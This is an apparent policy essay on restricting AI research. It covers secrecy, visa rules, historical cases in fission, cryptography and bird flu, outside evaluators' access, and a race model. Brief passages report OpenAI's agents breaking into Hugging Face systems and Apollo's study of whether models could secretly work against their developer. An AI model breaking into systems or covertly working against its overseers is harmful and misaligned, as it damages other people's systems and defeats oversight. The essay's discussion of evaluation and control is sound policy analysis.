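Information and skill are better described as *complements* than as substitutes, because having more of one makes the other more valuable. A sheet of music, for example, is worth more to a pianist than to somebody who cannot play. The talent argument treats information and skill as substitutes, which would mean that a country with enough skilled people need not worry about information.

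To anyone who obtains the Californian laboratory's halving method, it is worth half of what they spend on computing, multiplied by the chance that their staff can make it work. With a computing budget *B* and a chance of success *p*, the expected saving is *p* × *B*/2. Some invented figures show how quickly this grows:

| Who obtains the method | Computing budget | Chance of making it work | Expected saving |
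|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist | $10,000 | 10% | $500 |
| A university group | $1 million | 50% | $250,000 |
| A frontier developer | $1 billion | 90% | $450 million |

The hobbyist gains almost nothing, so a shortage of skill does protect the method from amateurs, but the developer gains nearly a million times as much. Governments worry most about rival states with good scientists, and companies worry most about other frontier developers. These rivals already have skilled people, so the shortage offers no protection from them. If the skilled people work for a dozen organisations, secrecy is useful mainly against those organisations.

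The nuclear cases fit this fairly well. Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two. This seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its staff still had to learn how to build a bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe when they received Fuchs's description. They still had to do the calculations and experiments, but MacKenzie notes that the description gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. A good AI team could use a list of failed experiments in the same way.

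Weights are the exception because they take little skill to run. An amateur who could never use the halving method might do considerable harm with the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computers. The talent argument holds for training methods only in the case of people who could not have built a frontier model anyway.

### Welcoming foreign researchers or restricting them

People usually offer the talent argument as a reason for openness. But if the most valuable knowledge is in people's heads, a government that wants to stop it from spreading has to control where those people go. Collins mapped twelve transfers of knowledge between laser laboratories, and four of them involved someone moving for a long period. A ministry could read his study as a reason to monitor researchers' travel and leave journals unrestricted.

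The United States already restricts researchers in several ways. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they had ties to institutions that support China's policy of using civilian technology for its military. President Biden kept the ban. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, directed agencies to make applicants for federal research grants disclose their foreign jobs and funding. It also requires universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run research security programmes covering areas such as foreign travel and cybersecurity. Since 2022 federal law has barred agencies from funding researchers who belong to certain foreign recruitment programmes.

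These rules were designed for universities and mostly don't cover frontier developers. Companies that pay for their own research don't apply for federal grants, and they usually hire foreigners on work visas, which the 2020 ban does not cover. Deemed export rules do apply to companies, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when the government's order shut its foreign staff out of its two best models.

The United States has also restricted what its own citizens may do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to develop or produce advanced chips at certain factories in China. Many engineers and executives had to choose between their jobs and their American status. A similar rule for AI training would directly target the people who carry unpublished know-how, which no rule about papers can do. But it would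 need a way to distinguish the secrets an employee knows from her general skill, which judges in trade secret cases already find difficult.

China also restricts its researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. At the same time, China is trying to attract foreigners, and in October 2025 it introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers who do not yet have a job offer. These policies make it easier for experts to arrive and harder for them to leave. A democracy mostly cannot adopt the restrictions on leaving, because it cannot easily forbid its residents to travel.

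Those who would welcome foreign researchers argue from how many of them stay. Suppose that an American laboratory is considering hiring 100 Chinese graduates and that CSET's old figure still holds, so ten of them will eventually leave the country. Excluding all 100 prevents ten departures but loses the laboratory 90 people who would have stayed. This makes sense only if the average person who leaves does more than nine times as much harm as the average person who stays does good. In addition, some of the excluded researchers will join a Chinese developer, which will gain their skill without having to recruit them from abroad.

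The best-known precedent is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. American officials accused him of being a communist and revoked his security clearance in 1950. They kept him in the country until 1955, partly so that what he knew would go out of date, and then let him return to China. His secrets may have been less valuable by then, but he was as able as before, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

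Restrictions can also drive away people they were never meant to affect. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, led to several failed prosecutions of academics. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after the campaign, and about 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, but even half that share would be a serious problem for a country that depends on recruiting such scientists. In its brief on the DeepSeek study, Stanford HAI urges American policymakers to compete harder for foreign talent and to improve scientific education at home.

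Those who favour restrictions can reply that some departures do much more harm than the average one. One engineer who takes the halving method to a rival with a billion-dollar computing budget could save it several hundred million dollars, and nine ordinary colleagues might not make up for that. This is a good argument for protecting particular jobs, and it would justify careful vetting of the few dozen people who know a developer's best unpublished methods. The vetting should apply whatever their nationality, since Americans can sell secrets too. But the argument gives little reason to turn away a doctoral student who has not yet learned any of those methods.

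Visa policy also has purposes unrelated to protecting secrets. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new petition for a skilled worker from abroad, on the grounds that companies were using the visas to replace Americans. The fee is negligible for a frontier developer that offers a researcher tens of millions of dollars, but significant for a university or a small start-up.

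### When models supply the skill

Both policies assume that the skills needed for AI research are found in people. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that trend continued, a shortage of researchers would soon limit developers much less than it does now. But Anthropic measured its own work and used its own models to rate it, so the figure needs independent support.

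The best independent test suggests the opposite, at least for the hardest part of the job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of the main questions from two unpublished papers to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional computing credit and full web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and the researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the result.

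The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to the human authors', but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents usually added caveats instead of redesigning the study. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

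Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were too poor for this to have changed the outcome, and have published material from the experiments for others to judge. Better models have come out since.

The two findings are compatible. Much of a developer's research is engineering, which the agents could do, and Anthropic's staff still supervise the work that Claude leads. On this evidence, models are beginning to replace the programmers who run experiments sooner than the scientists who choose the experiments and notice when they have failed. Good judgement would then become the scarce skill, which even fewer people might have.

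If models do take over more of the work, the talent argument becomes weaker. The reason for relying on skilled people is that a thief can copy a file but not a person, but a model that can do research is skill stored in a file. Someone who stole its weights could run hundreds of copies, given enough chips, without having to persuade anyone to emigrate. If the developer had also trained the model on its own code and internal discussions, the weights could contain know-how that nobody had written up as a method.

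Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI can replace skill in biology, because a beginner cannot tell when a model's instructions are wrong and still has to do the laboratory work by hand. This objection is weaker for AI research, where the model can write the code, run it and check whether the score improves. The objection still holds for the decisions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents got wrong, since no automatic score measures whether a question is worth asking or an approach worth abandoning. So for now, a rival would gain most from stolen weights if it already had good scientists to direct the model's work.

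## What happened when other fields restricted their research

Nobody has yet restricted AI papers on a large scale, so the best evidence about whether doing so would work comes from other fields. American physicists kept their work on nuclear fission out of the journals from 1940. The US government tried for more than twenty years to slow the spread of cryptography, and in 2011 it asked two teams of virologists to withhold details of their research on bird flu.

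### Nuclear fission, 1939–45

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled the Nazis, wanted scientists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed what followed from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he later agreed to abide by a majority vote.

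Szilard and his friends found a way to protect scientists' claims to their discoveries. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, and the journals would record the date but delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, where nearly all important American physics papers appeared, also helped.

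Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. It was the only group besides Columbia's then doing the crucial experiment, and it had already published in March that fission releases neutrons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, since as far as they knew only two refugees were behind it. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard did, without mentioning secrecy. The French also feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American press release had convinced them that the main facts were already out.

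On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, which then began to support research on uranium.

Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but Americans mostly continued. In April 1940 an American admiral told the physicists that they could censor themselves if they thought it necessary. That June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee, which passed the harmless ones and showed the sensitive ones only to selected researchers. The journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original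 dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, although it had no legal power.

By then newspapers had written about atomic bombs and the basic discoveries were public, but some of the remaining secrets were valuable. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found it suitable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the number, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. Later in 1940 German scientists measured it wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative, because a reactor is a long way from a bomb, but the case shows that a single number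 can matter in a field that is otherwise public.

Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, whose nuclei would split as uranium's do. Turner had not realised he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Two physicists at Berkeley nearly revealed this route in June 1940, when they published the first step of the process without noticing its connection to fission. Protests against their paper helped Breit win support for his committee.

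The censorship itself gave away some information. In February 1941 a Soviet physicist could still urge his government to study atomic weapons on the basis of recent research papers, most of them foreign (Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). In 1942 another Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that papers on nuclear topics had vanished from Western journals, concluded that the West was building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. According to Scientific Russia's short profile *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, intelligence reports later confirmed his suspicion. Those reports may have influenced Stalin more than Flerov's letter did. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union far more than any journal would have printed. Breit's committee could keep papers from outsiders, but it had no control over what people inside the project told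 a foreign government.

American physics became much less public. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had so little new, non-secret research to print that it was appearing once a month instead of twice. Three leading physicists debated in letters when to publish the research the journal had withheld, according to APS News (2024). Szilard had foreseen that secrecy would harm unknown young physicists the most, and suggested paying them extra for not publishing.

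### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government tried to stop The Progressive, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote it, said he had assembled it entirely from unclassified sources. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, nuclear information that American law treats as secret from the moment it is created.

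The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. He accepted that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, but said that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory then wrote to a senator and identified published sources that revealed the same secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. After another newspaper printed a second letter that disclosed the secret, the government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article that November.

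A government that sued over an AI paper assembled from public sources would likewise confirm that the combined information was valuable and encourage other people to look for the sources.

### Cryptography, 1977–2000

Until the 1970s, American research on codes took place almost entirely inside the government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American communications. Its officials accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without classified material but regarded the technique as classified anyway, according to a history of the dispute by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

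In July 1977 the engineering society IEEE received a letter warning that it and its authors might face prosecution under arms export law for publishing on cryptography. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress the work, and that a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, and told Hellman that the university would defend him but could not go to jail for him. Hellman presented his students' papers at an IEEE symposium that October to spare them the legal risk, and nobody prosecuted him.

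The patent office meanwhile imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler that three engineers in Seattle wanted to sell. It lifted both orders in 1978 after protests and wide press coverage. Inman also sought a law to control cryptography much as the Atomic Energy Act controls nuclear information, but an internal NSA history describes his bill as "dead on arrival".

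Reviewing grant applications did not work well either. The NSA approved one from Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who used the money to help invent RSA, a public-key system that came to secure most encrypted internet traffic. According to the agency's history, his proposal was too general for anyone to spot the threat. Reviewers of AI grants would have the same problem, because a proposal cannot describe a discovery nobody has made yet.

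In 1981 a committee of academics and the NSA's general counsel proposed a voluntary scheme. Cryptography researchers would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency could suggest changes or a delay. Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought voluntary review might lead to compulsory review, and that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers, objected to two, and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. It still worried that a major breakthrough might be published. The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it collapsed because cryptography had acquired so many uses.

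#### Export rules as a substitute for censorship

Having failed to control research, the government used export rules to control products. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that when the government refused to let strong encryption out of the country, most Americans didn't get it either. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build separate versions for foreign and domestic customers.

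A 1992 agreement made it easier to export certain encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits. An ordinary computer of the time could break a 40-bit message in about a month by trying every key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possibilities, and the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to try them all. The government allowed freer export of 56-bit products in 1998, but by then customers wanted 128 bits.

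Programmers also found ways around the rules. Philip Zimmermann's email program PGP used keys much longer than the rules allowed, and a grand jury investigated him for more than a year before dropping the matter. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book but still claimed control over the same code in electronic form.

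In January 2000 the Commerce Department largely dropped its limits on key length in exported encryption. By then online business needed encryption, Congress was close to passing a bill to loosen the rules, and European governments were loosening theirs. Diffie and Landau judge that the export policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

Inman later said the damage to intelligence gathering was smaller than he had feared, because few people outside governments wanted encryption at first. By 2014 he was more worried about weak security in American companies, citing the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet. Hellman had warned in 1977 that poor commercial cryptography could itself threaten national security.

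#### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. It told him he needed one for his paper, his source code and his written instructions. He sued, and the department later conceded that the paper needed no licence.

In May 1999 three federal appeals judges ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) treats source code as speech because cryptographers use it to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get official permission before they publish, which American courts rarely allow. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy,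 could delay a decision indefinitely, and did not have to defend their decisions in court.

The ruling is a weak precedent. In September 1999 the same court withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999)). The Commerce Department then changed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. The panel had also left two important questions open. It expressed no view on *object code*, the version of a program that a computer runs directly, and the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate danger.

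The panel's reasoning, if another court adopted it, would probably protect a paper on training methods better than a set of weights. Researchers write papers and source code for other people to read, while weights are more like object code, which people run but can barely read. The reasoning would also do little against a control on the Californian laboratory's halving method, as long as the laboratory wants to keep the method secret anyway. The reasoning would matter most if officials required researchers to get a licence before posting papers, especially if they gave no more explanation than Commerce Secretary Lutnick did in his June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

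### The bird flu papers, 2011–13

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that can be very dangerous to people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads in humans. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, feared that others could use the papers to make a dangerous virus. In December the board recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the work.

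The board could only advise, but both scientists agreed to submit shortened versions. This created a new legal problem. Export rules exempted openly shared research, but a paper with missing details no longer qualified, according to *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. An American AI team that agreed to show a paper only to selected colleagues could lose the fundamental research exclusion in the same way.

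Health officials in countries with bird flu needed the missing details, but nobody could find a workable way to give them to only some people. Michael Imperiale, a board member, called this a major reason the board changed its mind. At the end of March 2012, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised and clarified their papers, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

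NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help officials watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses. It also worried that other countries would cooperate less with the United States if the country seemed to withhold information useful to public health. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately, and that existing surveillance could not detect such a virus in time to use the information. The 18 experts had access to a classified briefing but still disagreed when weighing the risk of misuse against the benefit to surveillance, which is the comparison Shevlane and Dafoe recommend.

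The Dutch government still insisted that Fouchier get an export licence. He said in April that his team would "never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest, received the licence, and published in *Science* in June. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in September 2013. An appeals court annulled that judgment in July 2015, but on procedural grounds, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The appeal therefore did not settle whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper.

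The dispute delayed the two papers by several months and led to a worldwide pause in this kind of research, according to The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle*. The main discovery still became public, because the board disclosed in its own explanation that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. The board concluded that funders and institutions should look for such risks early in a project, since little can be done once a finished manuscript reaches a journal. In March 2012, a US policy took this approach for federally funded research. It would be harder to apply to frontier AI, which companies mostly fund themselves.

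### When restriction held, and how AI compares

These cases probably make secrecy look less effective than it is, because historians cannot study secrets that nobody has revealed. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before Diffie and Hellman did at Stanford. GCHQ kept the discovery secret until 1997, but this achieved little once Diffie and Hellman had found the method too. Agencies may have kept other methods secret that no outsider has rediscovered.

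The cases also differ in several ways at once, so they cannot show which difference mattered most. A world war and a shortage of bomb material both helped the censorship of fission research. The controls on cryptography had neither advantage, and the internet made them harder to enforce. Still, restriction seems to have worked better when few groups could do the research, those groups agreed to keep quiet, outsiders lacked some physical ingredient, and civilians had little use for the results.

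Wallerstein thought that voluntary review suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the work. AI research as a whole is far larger. Going by Coakley and colleagues' figures, five conferences accepted more than 11,000 experimental papers in 2024. If reviewers objected to the same share as the NSA did, 2 in 46, they would have to negotiate over nearly 500 papers from those conferences alone. But only a few developers can afford to test a new method in a full-sized training run, so reviewing their unpublished work would be much more manageable. Small numbers do not guarantee agreement, though, since the only two groups doing the crucial fission experiment in March 1939 disagreed.

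Agreement became easier in 1940 because the physicists on Breit's side feared the same enemy. American and Chinese AI developers have no such common enemy, and DeepSeek has published methods that its American competitors keep secret. But a developer that has found something nobody else knows can keep it secret without anyone's agreement. Szilard similarly argued in 1939 that if Columbia stopped publishing, it could still read Joliot's results while Joliot could not read Columbia's. Frontier developers already have this advantage, since they can read DeepSeek's papers without publishing their own methods. They would lose it if Beijing restricted Chinese publications too.

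The difficulty of obtaining plutonium did much to limit the harm from leaked nuclear secrets. The Soviet Union still had to build a plutonium industry after it received Fuchs's description, and readers of The Progressive had no plutonium to use. Encryption had no such physical bottleneck, because anyone with a computer could run the published methods. Repeating the flu research required a specialised laboratory, which would stop an amateur but not a well-equipped state.

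Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Very few companies can make them, a frontier training run needs tens of thousands, and the United States has restricted sales to China since 2022. If chips remain scarce, a stolen training method is less useful to a rival that doesn't have enough to run it at full scale.

But chips are much harder to control than plutonium. Companies sell them in huge numbers for ordinary commercial use, and customers can rent them in other countries. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then two years from now 10,000 chips will do as much as 90,000 do today. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall nearly as fast. Controlling chips also limits the use of leaked weights less than the use of leaked methods, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips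 than training it.

Of the conditions for restricting research, low civilian demand is the one AI meets least well. Inman recalled that in the 1970s the only buyers of encryption outside governments were drug dealers, and the controls became untenable once ordinary businesses needed encryption. Even in 1939, the prospect of nuclear power was one of Joliot's reasons for publishing. AI already has an enormous civilian market, and the June 2026 order took Fable 5 away from ordinary customers.

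That market is less of an obstacle to keeping training methods secret. Businesses can use a model through the developer's servers without learning how it was trained, whereas an encryption product has to run its method on the customer's computer. A government could therefore restrict unpublished training methods without depriving customers of anything they now have, though it might slow the development of later models. Restricting the models themselves would be more like the encryption rules, which left Americans with weaker security for years.

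The restrictions on encryption also had to last a long time to be useful, because the NSA expected to use some of its coding equipment for decades. A lead in AI methods may be worth protecting for only a few months, so a restriction on AI research could work even if people got around it within a year or two.

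## What secrecy does to safety checks, racing and public oversight

A company that keeps its training methods from rivals also keeps them from the outsiders who check whether its models are safe. These outsiders often need the same information a rival would want. To judge a company's claim that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, for example, an outsider has to know what the testers asked and how hard they tried to get round the safeguards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting such tests. They argued that the public can trust developers only if it knows how they run tests and how the results affect their decisions.

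Outsiders can find some faults by examining a developer's argument. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

A misleading account is harder to detect from outside. METR later compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. No one could have established this from the public version alone.

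Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the models they test, little information and little time, which makes their tests less rigorous.

### What evaluators may publish

On 13 October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's follow-up two days later, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, cites a person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings who said that information a company considers crucial property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

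RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* summarises the companies' replies to Reuters. Anthropic said it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, but that evaluators chose their own methods and reached their own conclusions. OpenAI said it did not insist on editing whole texts, though it usually removed confidential information.

OpenAI had gone further than this with a report on a July attack in which its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI removed unpublished data but also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said their main conclusions had survived, but a company does not need to change a report's tone to protect a trade secret. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection from retaliation by the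 companies.

Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees would have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what was removed. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

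METR's report of 5 November shows how much information readers can lose to redaction. It came from a separate project that began before these terms existed and allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. METR studied internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably explained most of the increase.

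METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, according to the AI blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drove the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker one to withhold a measurement of how fast the models are improving,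 because a rival cannot copy a measurement. Outsiders cannot see what Anthropic removed, so they cannot tell how much of it was methods and how much was measurements.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. One of the evaluators, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. OpenAI may ask for redactions, even of evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

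Apollo also faces limits on publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer says that managers ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but also from true accounts that nobody wrote down. Apollo can still tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, argues that these agreements fall short of that.

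The companies also choose their evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its work but accepts free use of the companies' models, some of which it needs for its own research. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to criticise it, even if the contract allows criticism.

### The government's testing centre stops publishing

A government could publish tests without a company's approval. In the United States, this was partly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body whose researchers examined Fable 5's safeguards in June. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

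The centre stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026, and in August members of Congress began asking why. When the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) came out on 8 November, the centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing research. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre, but pointed to President Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" and a report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science advisers.

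Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or tone down findings to suit the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, said the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others think closer contact with Trump could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

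A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same, which is a reason to remove such details from publications but not to stop publishing altogether. Britain's AI Security Institute published its estimates of open-weight models' cyberattack abilities in July without including attack instructions. The American centre's silence also makes disputes such as the one over Fable 5 harder to settle, because the public hears only from the company and from officials who want to restrict it.

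### How openness affects a race

Openness can also change how carefully developers work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom distinguished between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He worried that sharing technical work could eventually make the race to build advanced AI closer. He thought openness about capabilities might do so too, but he made an exception for safety techniques.

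A close race is dangerous because it leaves the leading developer less time for safety work. With a lead of 12 months, a developer can test a model for six months and still release it first. If it publishes its methods and the lead shrinks to one month, it has to skip most of the testing or let a rival release first. Bostrom's concern applies only if the leader would use the time for safety. If it would release its model immediately anyway, keeping its methods secret gives the public no extra protection.

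*Racing to the Precipice*, an earlier paper by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, models such a race mathematically. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it dislikes losing to that rival.

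In an example with two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and *e* = 0.5, each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would win about 60% of the time, but the added risk of disaster would reduce its expected value to 0.74. Larger cuts would reduce it further.

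Now suppose both teams learn that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. If the leader stays completely safe, the other team can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. That gives it an expected value of almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it lets the leader win. The leader can foresee this, so it has to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

The leader is sure of winning only when it has cut its safety to 0.4. To beat it, the other team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth no more to that team than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). The leader therefore wins with a 60% risk of disaster, whereas the race was completely safe when nobody knew the capabilities.

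In general, when two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is at most the gap between those capabilities divided by *e*. In this example, a leader with a gap of 0.5 or more can be completely safe and still win. Knowing each other's capabilities is therefore harmful when the teams are close. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk of disaster is at least 42%, compared with zero when neither team knows even its own capability.

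The model has a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can learn from smaller accidents. Secrecy also cannot make developers completely ignorant of each other's progress again, because public tests already show roughly how close they are. A company that hides its best unreleased system might reduce the pressure on its rivals, but it might also lead them to overestimate the threat.

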